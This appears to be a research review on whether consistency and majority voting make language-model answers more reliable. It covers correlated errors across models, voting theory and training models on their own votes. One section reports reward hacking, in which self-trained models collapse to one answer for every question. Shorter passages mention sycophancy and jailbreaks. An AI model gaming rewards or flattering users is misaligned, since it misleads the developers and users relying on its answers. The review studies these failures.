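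Consistent answers can become more trustworthy as models grow, even when a larger share of the models' errors is stable. Suppose a small model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and makes 300 unstable errors and 100 stable ones. A larger model gets 800 right and makes 100 errors of each kind. If 90% of right answers are stable in both cases, a stable answer is right 84% of the time for the small model and 88% for the large one. But the consistency test is weaker for the large model, because it catches only half of the errors, compared with three quarters for the small model, and r/w falls from 3.6 to 1.8.

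Mehta's results fit this pattern. Claude was the most accurate and most consistent of the four agents, and about 61% of its errors came on consistent tasks, compared with 25% of Llama's. But the trend may not continue in today's leading models. Most of their failures on the simple tasks of *Humanity's First Exam* varied between attempts.

Tan and colleagues also compared four ways to detect errors. For each model they built one test set with only stable errors and another with an equal number of unstable ones, and added the same number of right answers to each. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of questions:

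| Detector | AUROC on unstable errors | AUROC on stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings across samples) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe with a second model added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

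The low range for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition of a stable error. Token probability has a milder form of the same problem, because an answer has to be probable to appear 16 times in a row. The other two rows are more informative. Both of those detectors also did worse on stable errors, even though the definition doesn't require the model to call its answer true or its internal state to look as it does for a right answer.

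The probe in the table is a small neural network that reads the numbers inside the model as it finishes its answer, and predicts whether the answer is wrong. In the last row, the researchers also passed the question and answer to a second model and trained another probe on its internal state. They combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

Different models often make different stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. This observation led to the method, whose weight λ was chosen by trying values from 0 to 1 on separate questions.

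Larger second models helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on its own, 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.879 with the 70-billion-parameter one. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the first model's internal state added nothing. This suggests that part of the gain comes from a stronger model's ability to answer more of the questions correctly. The method needs access to the models' internals, and its probes must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Once trained, it can be used on questions that have no answer key.

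### Are more consistent models safer?

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models from five companies to see whether it is wise to choose the more consistent of two models. They measured whether a model's judgments fit its own output, which is different from whether it gives the same answer when asked again. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. In others, it writes an example of a concept, or an argument with a deliberate flaw, and then judges what it wrote.

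The researchers compared each model's self-agreement score with how often it repeated mistakes from a collection that doctors had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of these mistakes, after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, a model that scored 0.3 higher had about 1.4 times the odds of repeating a mistake (coefficient 1.116).

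That association comes from differences between models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared medical concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). A hospital therefore could not use the score to tell which topics its chosen model was likely to get wrong.

Even between models the evidence is weak, because the researchers compared only ten models and the link weakened considerably when they left out one of their twelve tests, in which a model writes an answer supported by incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a general tendency to say yes. A model that approves of most things would agree with its own output more often, and it might also accept medical advice that leaves out a necessary warning.

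## Does a majority vote bring the answer closer to the truth?

A tester can also use agreement to choose an answer instead of judging one. In a *majority vote*, the tester collects several answers to a question and keeps the most common one, even if it has less than half the votes. The answers may come from one model or several.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the single-model version, self-consistency. The method has three steps:

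1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample 40 replies to the question.
3. Take the final answer from each reply, ignore the reasoning and keep the most frequent answer.

In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, Google's model PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled replies reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang, Wei and colleagues reasoned that different correct lines of thought lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

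Majority voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, and on a set of common-sense questions from 75.3% to 81.6%. It used no answer key, extra training or second model to check the replies. Most of the gain came from the first five or ten samples. Weighting each vote by the probability of the reply made almost no difference, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong replies.

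Majority voting did not help when the model could not do the task. UL2, a much smaller model, scored 0% with and without the vote when it had to join the last letters of four words. On yes/no questions about coin flips, it scored about 50% either way.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the mathematics of majority votes to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is right. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half (competence), and that knowing whether one voter is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is (independence). Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

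Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic works in reverse:

| Votes | Each vote right 60% of the time | Each vote right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
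| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% |

With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. A vote among 25 of its answers will nearly always pick the right one. This helps to explain why voting brings large gains in arithmetic, where a slip can lead to almost any number. On a yes/no question, every wrong vote goes to the same answer, so the right answer needs more than half of the votes to win.

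### What more votes converge on

Samples from one model meet the independence assumption if the question and settings are fixed and each sample comes from a new conversation. But the competence assumption fails when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and adding votes then makes the majority vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

Suppose a model answers a set of yes/no questions. On 70% of them it is right 80% of the time, and on the other 30% it is right 30% of the time:

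| Votes per question | Accuracy on easier questions | Accuracy on harder questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 69.2% |
| 9 | 98% | 10% | 71.6% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 2% | 70.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

As votes are added, overall accuracy approaches the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right, which is 70% here. It briefly rises above 70% because a few votes are enough to get most of the easier questions right, while some of the harder ones still come out right by chance. After nine votes, accuracy has little left to gain on the easier questions and keeps falling on the harder ones. If the proportions were reversed, so that 70% of the questions were hard, voting would lower accuracy from 45% to 30%.

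On the graduate science questions in GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time in Ding's study. Taking more samples of the same kind would not have changed that.

Dietrich (2008) concluded that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions at once. The model in the table shows how one can hold while the other fails. For any one question, its votes are independent, but on the harder questions it is right less than half of the time. For a question picked at random, each vote has a 65% chance of being right, so competence holds. But the votes are then not independent, because one wrong vote suggests that the question is hard and that the other votes are probably wrong too. A tester who ignored this would expect the majority of 25 votes to be right 94% of the time, but the true figure is 70.5%.

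### How many votes is a panel worth?

A second model's most common answer may differ from the first's, so a vote between models can correct an error that one of them makes every time. How well this works depends on how often the models are wrong on the same questions. Statisticians measure this by the correlation r between the models' errors, which is 0 if one model's errors give no information about the other's and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions.

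Score each error as 1 and each right answer as 0, and let v be the variance of one model's scores. The average of n independent scores has a variance of v/n. If every pair of models has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The panel's average is therefore only as steady as that of a smaller number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine votes with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 9/4.2, or about two, independent votes. Adding more voters with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/r, which is 2.5 in this case. The formula also works for samples from a single model. In the example with easier and harder questions, two votes have a correlation of 0.23 across the whole set, so 25 samples are equivalent to about four independent ones.

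Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli counted their most common label as right. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models' votes worth 2.2 independent votes.

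A majority vote of nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 pairs, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the vote would have been right on about 94% if the models had the same error rates but made their errors independently. All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent errors. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, even when they used the answer key to give accurate models more weight.

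Comparing the panel with the best model understates the benefit of voting, because nobody can tell which model is best without an answer key. The nine models averaged 67.5% on the 1,000 pairs, so the vote scored 4.5 points higher than a model picked at random would on average. Some of the errors are also doubtful, since people often disagreed about these sentences and several models may have shared a reasonable minority reading. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

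A panel can outperform its best member even when its number of effective votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel of 21 AI judges that checked labels for online shopping data. The judges had an average correlation of 0.36, which the formula converts to about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every one of its members. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

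### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. For 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

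Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also uses the models' probabilities:

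similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two answers, one drawn from each model, will match. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options should match 65% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they actually match 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.28.

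The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, especially among models trained to follow instructions. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Both studies compare the models with an imaginary pair that spreads its errors evenly across the wrong options. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would choose some of the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also add to the shared errors, because two good models that both give the true answer would be marked wrong together. These problems matter little when deciding how far to trust a vote, because shared errors make it less reliable whatever their cause. But they make it harder to conclude that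 the models themselves are becoming more alike.

### The Colombian law benchmark

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested a vote among 15 more recent models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The most common answer among the 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

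In Manrique and colleagues' study, the majority vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of about 75%. It beat 11 of the models and lost to the four strongest. These results are more favourable to voting than the study's conclusion that it does not help. A lawyer who knows which model is best on Colombian law should use it, but otherwise the vote is the better choice.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and the researchers write that the collective "knows" the answer. The figure is weak evidence for that, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of the questions.

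Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the questions. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A panel of any size would struggle with these, because all its members would receive the same defective question.

### Does it help to mix model families?

Testers often choose models from different developers in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how much this achieves when two models check the same claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

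p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

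Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. For their main comparison, they trained probes on the models' internal states to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

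The rise occurred because two of the five families contained only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed pairs, which made mixed pairs look worse. Without them, the second probe gave 8.4% for both kinds of pair. Results for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a tester can infer little about how many errors two models share from the fact that they come from different companies. The tester can learn more by measuring the models' error rates on a sample of claims with known answers.

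### Why one overlap was only 9.6%

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's stable errors. This seems to contradict the earlier findings, mainly because the studies divide by different totals. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's stable errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly.

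Tan and colleagues also set a stricter condition. Their models answered in their own words, so there were far more than three possible wrong answers, and Llama had to repeat the error in every sample. In this invented example, one set of answers gives both a high and a low figure:

| Questions on which Qwen makes a stable error | 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama is also wrong in its greedy answer | 50 |
| Llama's greedy answer is the same wrong answer as Qwen's | 25 |
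| Llama also repeats that answer in all 15 further samples | 10 |

Among the questions that both models get wrong, their answers match 50% of the time. By Tan and colleagues' measure, the overlap is 10%.

The right figure depends on what it will be used for. Someone using a second model to check a stable error wants to know how often that model will repeat the mistake, so the total should include the questions the second model gets right. If two models have already agreed, the user needs a third figure, the share of their matching answers that are wrong. Neither study's percentage gives that share directly.

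### *Consensus is Not Verification*

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case against majority voting in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They argue that sampling a model more times does not reliably make its answers more truthful unless something outside the vote can check them.

They tested five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters on yes/no questions, drawing 25 answers to each question at two temperatures. They also pooled the five models' answers into votes of 125. The table shows their results at a temperature of 1, averaged over the models:

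| Questions | Number | One answer | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 35 | 20% | 19% |
| BoolQ (facts) | 100 | 72% | 74% |
| Predict-the-Future (events after the models' training) | 100 | 51% | 50% |
| Com2Sense (common sense, four models) | 100 | 64% | 46% |

The researchers tried four other ways to combine the answers, including taking the answer with the highest stated confidence, weighting votes by confidence, and weighting votes by how popular the model expected the answer to be. No method consistently beat a single answer. The models predicted how other models would vote more accurately than they estimated whether their own answers were right.

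The fourth method, the "surprisingly popular" rule, picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose voters are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 80% think it is, and 20% know it is not. The uninformed voters expect 95% to say "yes". The informed voters know the mistake is common and expect 80% to say "yes". The average prediction is therefore 92% for "yes" and 8% for "no". "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than predicted, so the rule correctly picks "no". The rule needs a minority of voters who know the answer and also know that most others don't.

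The researchers tested whether models agree even when there is no correct answer. They showed the models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than they would by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. The researchers conclude that the models share built-in tendencies as well as knowledge.

The experiment shows that two models can agree even when there is no correct answer. Kappa corrects for a model's tendency to pick one letter, such as C, so the agreement must depend on the string. The models may be picking a letter that appears in it. If the strings use the 94 visible characters on a standard keyboard, about three quarters of the strings contain at least one capital from A to D. Two models that both copied such a letter would often agree, but this would not explain why they give the same wrong answers about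 history or medicine.

### How far the results go

The tests are too small to rule out moderate gains. With 100 questions, each score is uncertain by about nine points in either direction, so the tests could easily miss a gain like the one Wang, Wei and colleagues found on BoolQ, which was about four points (from 74.2% to 78.4%). Wang, Wei and colleagues also had their model write out its reasoning before each vote, so it could reach the same answer by different routes. That isn't possible with the basic prompt Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used, which asked for just "yes" or "no". Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested none of the leading commercial models.

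The makers of Humanity's Last Exam tested candidate questions on leading models and kept those the models got wrong. For yes/no questions, this selects the ones where models tend to choose the wrong answer, so later models with similar tendencies will also score below 50%. The researchers take accuracies far below 50% as evidence that models systematically favor wrong answers, but this selection is a simpler explanation. An exam built this way can't show how often majority votes fail on ordinary questions.

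The drop in accuracy on Com2Sense looks like a fault in the data or the scoring. For GPT-oss-120B, 65% of single answers were right, but only 41% of majority votes were. For both figures to be true, the right answer must have received an average of at least 40% of the samples on the questions where it lost the vote. Many of those votes would have gone the other way with a fresh set of samples, but when the researchers sampled again at a different temperature, the winner changed in only 1.5% of cases on this benchmark.

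The paper is also inconsistent about the surprisingly popular rule. According to its main text, the rule points away from the truth on Humanity's Last Exam, where doing the opposite would be right 80% of the time. According to the appendix, the rule "yields large gains" on the same exam and lowers accuracy on BoolQ. The results for single models support neither of the appendix's claims. On the exam, the rule did about as well as a majority vote, and on BoolQ it did slightly better than a majority vote for three of the five models.

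Majority voting can improve answers in mathematics without a verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues gained 17.9 points on GSM8K this way, because right answers matched each other more often than wrong ones did. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues claim instead that votes succeed in mathematics because a verifier can filter out the wrong answers. Yet their own figures fit the first explanation, since the most frequent answer was wrong on only 4% to 26% of problems in one mathematics benchmark, depending on the model.

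On yes/no questions that these models answered in much the same way every time, a majority vote over 25 answers was about as accurate as a single answer. This is expected, because voting can correct an error only when a model's answers vary.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures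 had been independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 such cases would be expected. Most of the faults were due to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which had the same wording for all the agents.

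Voting still helped a great deal. In the million cases, a single program failed 387 times on average, while a vote of three failed 131 times. If the failures had been independent, a typical trio would have failed less than once.

The average for trios combines two very different outcomes. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. The others failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than a single program did. Voting gave these trios no protection, because at least two of the three programs failed on the same cases. An engineer who saw only the votes could not have known which kind of trio was running.

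## What happens when models are trained to agree with themselves?

A majority vote selects an answer without changing the model. Developers can also train a model on its own votes by treating the winning answer as if it came from an answer key. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Sample many answers to a question.
2. Take the most frequent answer as correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each sample that matches it and 0 to the others.
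4. Update the model so that rewarded answers become more likely.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called this test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the test questions themselves, but never sees their answers. For each question, the researchers used 64 samples for the vote and 32 of those for the update. Their update algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each sample's reward with the rewards of other samples for the same question:

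advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Once all the samples for a question agree, every advantage is zero and the question no longer directly affects training.

The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were right before and after training. The first three benchmarks contain mathematics problems.

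| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains on GPQA are small, probably in part because wrong answers can easily match when there are only four options. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well when trained to agree with itself as when trained on the true answers.

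Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest, a surprisingly small gap if it was failing because the mathematics was too hard. Its replies to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and replies were limited to 3,072. After training, its replies to those problems averaged 624 tokens, and 71% were right. The model may have learned to finish its replies and state an answer the scoring software could read.

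### Two questions at 60%

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to each of two questions. When asked for the capital of Australia, it gives the right answer, "Canberra", 60% of the time. When asked about the car wash, it gives the wrong answer, "walk", 60% of the time. Its accuracy is 60% on the first question and 40% on the second, or 50% on average.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated the effect of training on a vote until the model fully adapts to it. The odds of the winning answer are multiplied by e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If this factor is 2, the odds go from 1.5:1 to 3:1, then 6:1, and so on:

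| Updates | "Canberra" (right) | "Walk" (wrong) | Average accuracy | Two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 50% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% | 99.9% |

Consistency becomes almost perfect, but accuracy does not change. Each real update moves the model only part of the way there, but He and colleagues proved that the probability of the most common answer approaches 100% if that answer stays the most common and each update makes it more likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that you generally can't tell that the most common answer is wrong without outside information.

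An experiment in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) came close to this example. Hwang and Hwang chose 128 MATH-500 problems so that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 updates, the model's accuracy on single attempts had risen from 35.4% to 48.1%, near the 50% expected if it settled on its original most common answer to every problem.

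Accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become stable. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, again with two possible answers each. It is right 95% of the time on 50 of them, 60% of the time on 30, and 40% of the time on 20. If training drives every question to its modal answer, the results are:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 73.5% | 80% |
| Questions with ten identical answers out of ten | 30 | 100 |
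| Share of those answered correctly | 99.6% | 80% |

Training a model to agree with itself improves accuracy by 6.5 points, but the consistency test no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The test let through almost no errors before training and lets through all 20 afterwards.

The calculation treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one question can change its most common answer to another. He and colleagues trained a model on single problems, rewarding its confidence instead of agreement. On 22 of 25 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. But when they trained on six problems where the most rewarded sample was mostly wrong, the model's answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. Such transfer could help explain why, in Zuo and colleagues'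 study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single attempts on AMC after training beat its original majority vote by more than 20 points.

### Correct rewards from a wrong vote

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial votes on AIME 2024 were right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose 5 of 32 samples share a wrong answer and the other 27 each give a different wrong answer. The shared answer wins the vote, but the other 27 samples correctly get a reward of 0, so 84% of the rewards are correct.

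Zuo and colleagues think this is one reason the method works on hard problems. But in this example, all five samples that training promotes are wrong, so the share of correct rewards is a poor measure of what the model learns.

The effect is worse when the right answer is a sizeable minority. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 are wrong in other ways. The GRPO formula gives the common wrong answer an advantage of about +0.88 and the right one about −1.13. Training then pushes the model away from the right answer, which it was giving almost a third of the time. When Shen and colleagues checked the rewards in a training run on MATH-500, about 94% were correct both early and late in the run. In the final stage, 82% of the incorrect rewards went to wrong answers.

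### Prolonged training

*TTRL* used small test sets. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own votes over larger sets of problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* The model's average accuracy on three other mathematics tests roughly doubled, and early in training it kept pace with a model trained on the true answers. On DAPO, a difficult set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed.

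The model's reward for agreeing with itself rose sharply as its accuracy fell. It began to produce an almost random string of tokens followed by the same final answer to every question. Giving one answer to everything guarantees agreement, so it earns the maximum reward. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They tried five rewards based on the model's agreement with itself or its confidence, and tuned the training settings for each. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

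Models get worse at some problems well before their overall accuracy falls. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems across three models and two benchmarks. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and continued to do so. They learned to solve another 0.7% and got worse on 21.6%.

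For Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues count 53.8% of the problems as degraded, although accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If the model had always answered the degraded problems incorrectly after training, its accuracy could have been at most 46.2%. Many of the losses must therefore have been partial, unless the two figures come from different points in training. The claim that far more problems went from right to wrong than the reverse is too strong for this model, though the damage is still substantial.

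Lin and colleagues also measured how often the winning answer changed from one update to the next. These changes became rare before accuracy visibly dropped, so a decline in changes can serve as a warning that doesn't require an answer key. But votes also settle when the model has found the right answer, so the warning can be false.

### Why the number of questions matters

He et al. trained the same model on problem sets of different sizes, for 600 updates each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more.

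Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race. Some parameters mainly affect one question, while others push all the answers in the same direction, for example towards the number 0. With N questions, each question-specific parameter gets only 1/N of the training, but the shared ones get a contribution from every question. A larger set therefore slows the process by which questions settle on their own answers, leaving more time for a common answer to take over. In a simplified model with two possible answers per question, the critical number of questions is roughly

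N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here λ is the strength of the shared influence and δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the process. Models that begin more confident have a smaller G, so they can train on more questions before collapsing. Halving λ raises the threshold about fourfold.

Ding tested the idea on a small network that judged which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version designed to cancel the shared influence never collapsed, and adding a strong enough shared influence back made nearly every run collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a tiny network, but the theory was less successful at forecasting collapse. Its predictions were right in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse would have been.

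### What delays collapse

Shafayat and colleagues avoided the worst of the collapse by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers, for which 1% of DAPO was enough, and stopping when accuracy peaked. Training also became more stable when they collected all the votes from the original model before training began. This breaks the feedback loop, but any wrong votes stay in the training data.

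They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by the model's accuracy or by the winning answer's share of the vote. The model then kept improving through three passes over the data. Selecting by vote share needs no answer key, but it can't remove a problem on which the model always gives the same wrong answer. The same limit applies to *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), which rewards only strong majorities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) draws its training signal from reworded questions as well as the originals, which can help when an error depends on the wording.

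Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers. If N of G samples give the same answer, each gets an extra c × ln(G/N). When seven of eight samples agree, each of the seven gets 1 + c ln(8/7), and the odd one out gets c ln 8. The rare answer therefore gets more only if c exceeds 1/ln 7, or about 0.514. With c at 0.6, at most 2% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer after 200 updates, compared with 66% to 79% without the bonus.

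With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was right on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it. But accuracy on a single attempt was lower, at 36.5% compared with 48.1%. The bonus applies equally to all answers, so it can stop a right minority answer from disappearing but can't make it the majority answer. When Ding tried a bonus for varied answers across questions, the small network stopped giving the same answer to every question, but its accuracy still fell to chance.

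Verified answers add information that the votes lack. Shen and colleagues trained a separate model on labelled problems to check the winning answer and, if it rejected that answer, the runner-up. This improved accuracy over plain vote training in all nine comparisons. With the larger of two checkers, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AMC problems rose from 56.1% to 59.4%. *GeoMin* (2026) used labelled problems to judge when the model's own rewards were reliable and, with 10% of the labels, outperformed fully supervised training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) addresses which problems are most worth labelling.

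He and colleagues still recommend vote training for small, specialised sets of questions. On 40 AMC problems, accuracy rose and remained stable. They then selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on these made the errors more consistent, yet the model improved on AIME and AMC without collapsing. This supports using the method to improve a model's general performance, but it would not help a user who needed correct answers to those 32 problems.

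### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Developers can also train a model to answer consistently across versions of a prompt. Models often change an answer to match the user's opinion, a fault called *sycophancy*. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record a model's reply to a plain prompt, add an irrelevant cue such as a leading question, and train the model to give the same reply. A second version of the method trains the model to match its internal activations on the plain prompt instead of the text of its reply.

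The two versions reduced sycophancy equally well in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Matching the text worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Because the target replies come from the model itself, developers don't have to train it on old replies that may reflect weaker abilities or outdated rules.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures the influence of a cue as

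shift = P(suggested answer | cue) − P(suggested answer | no cue)

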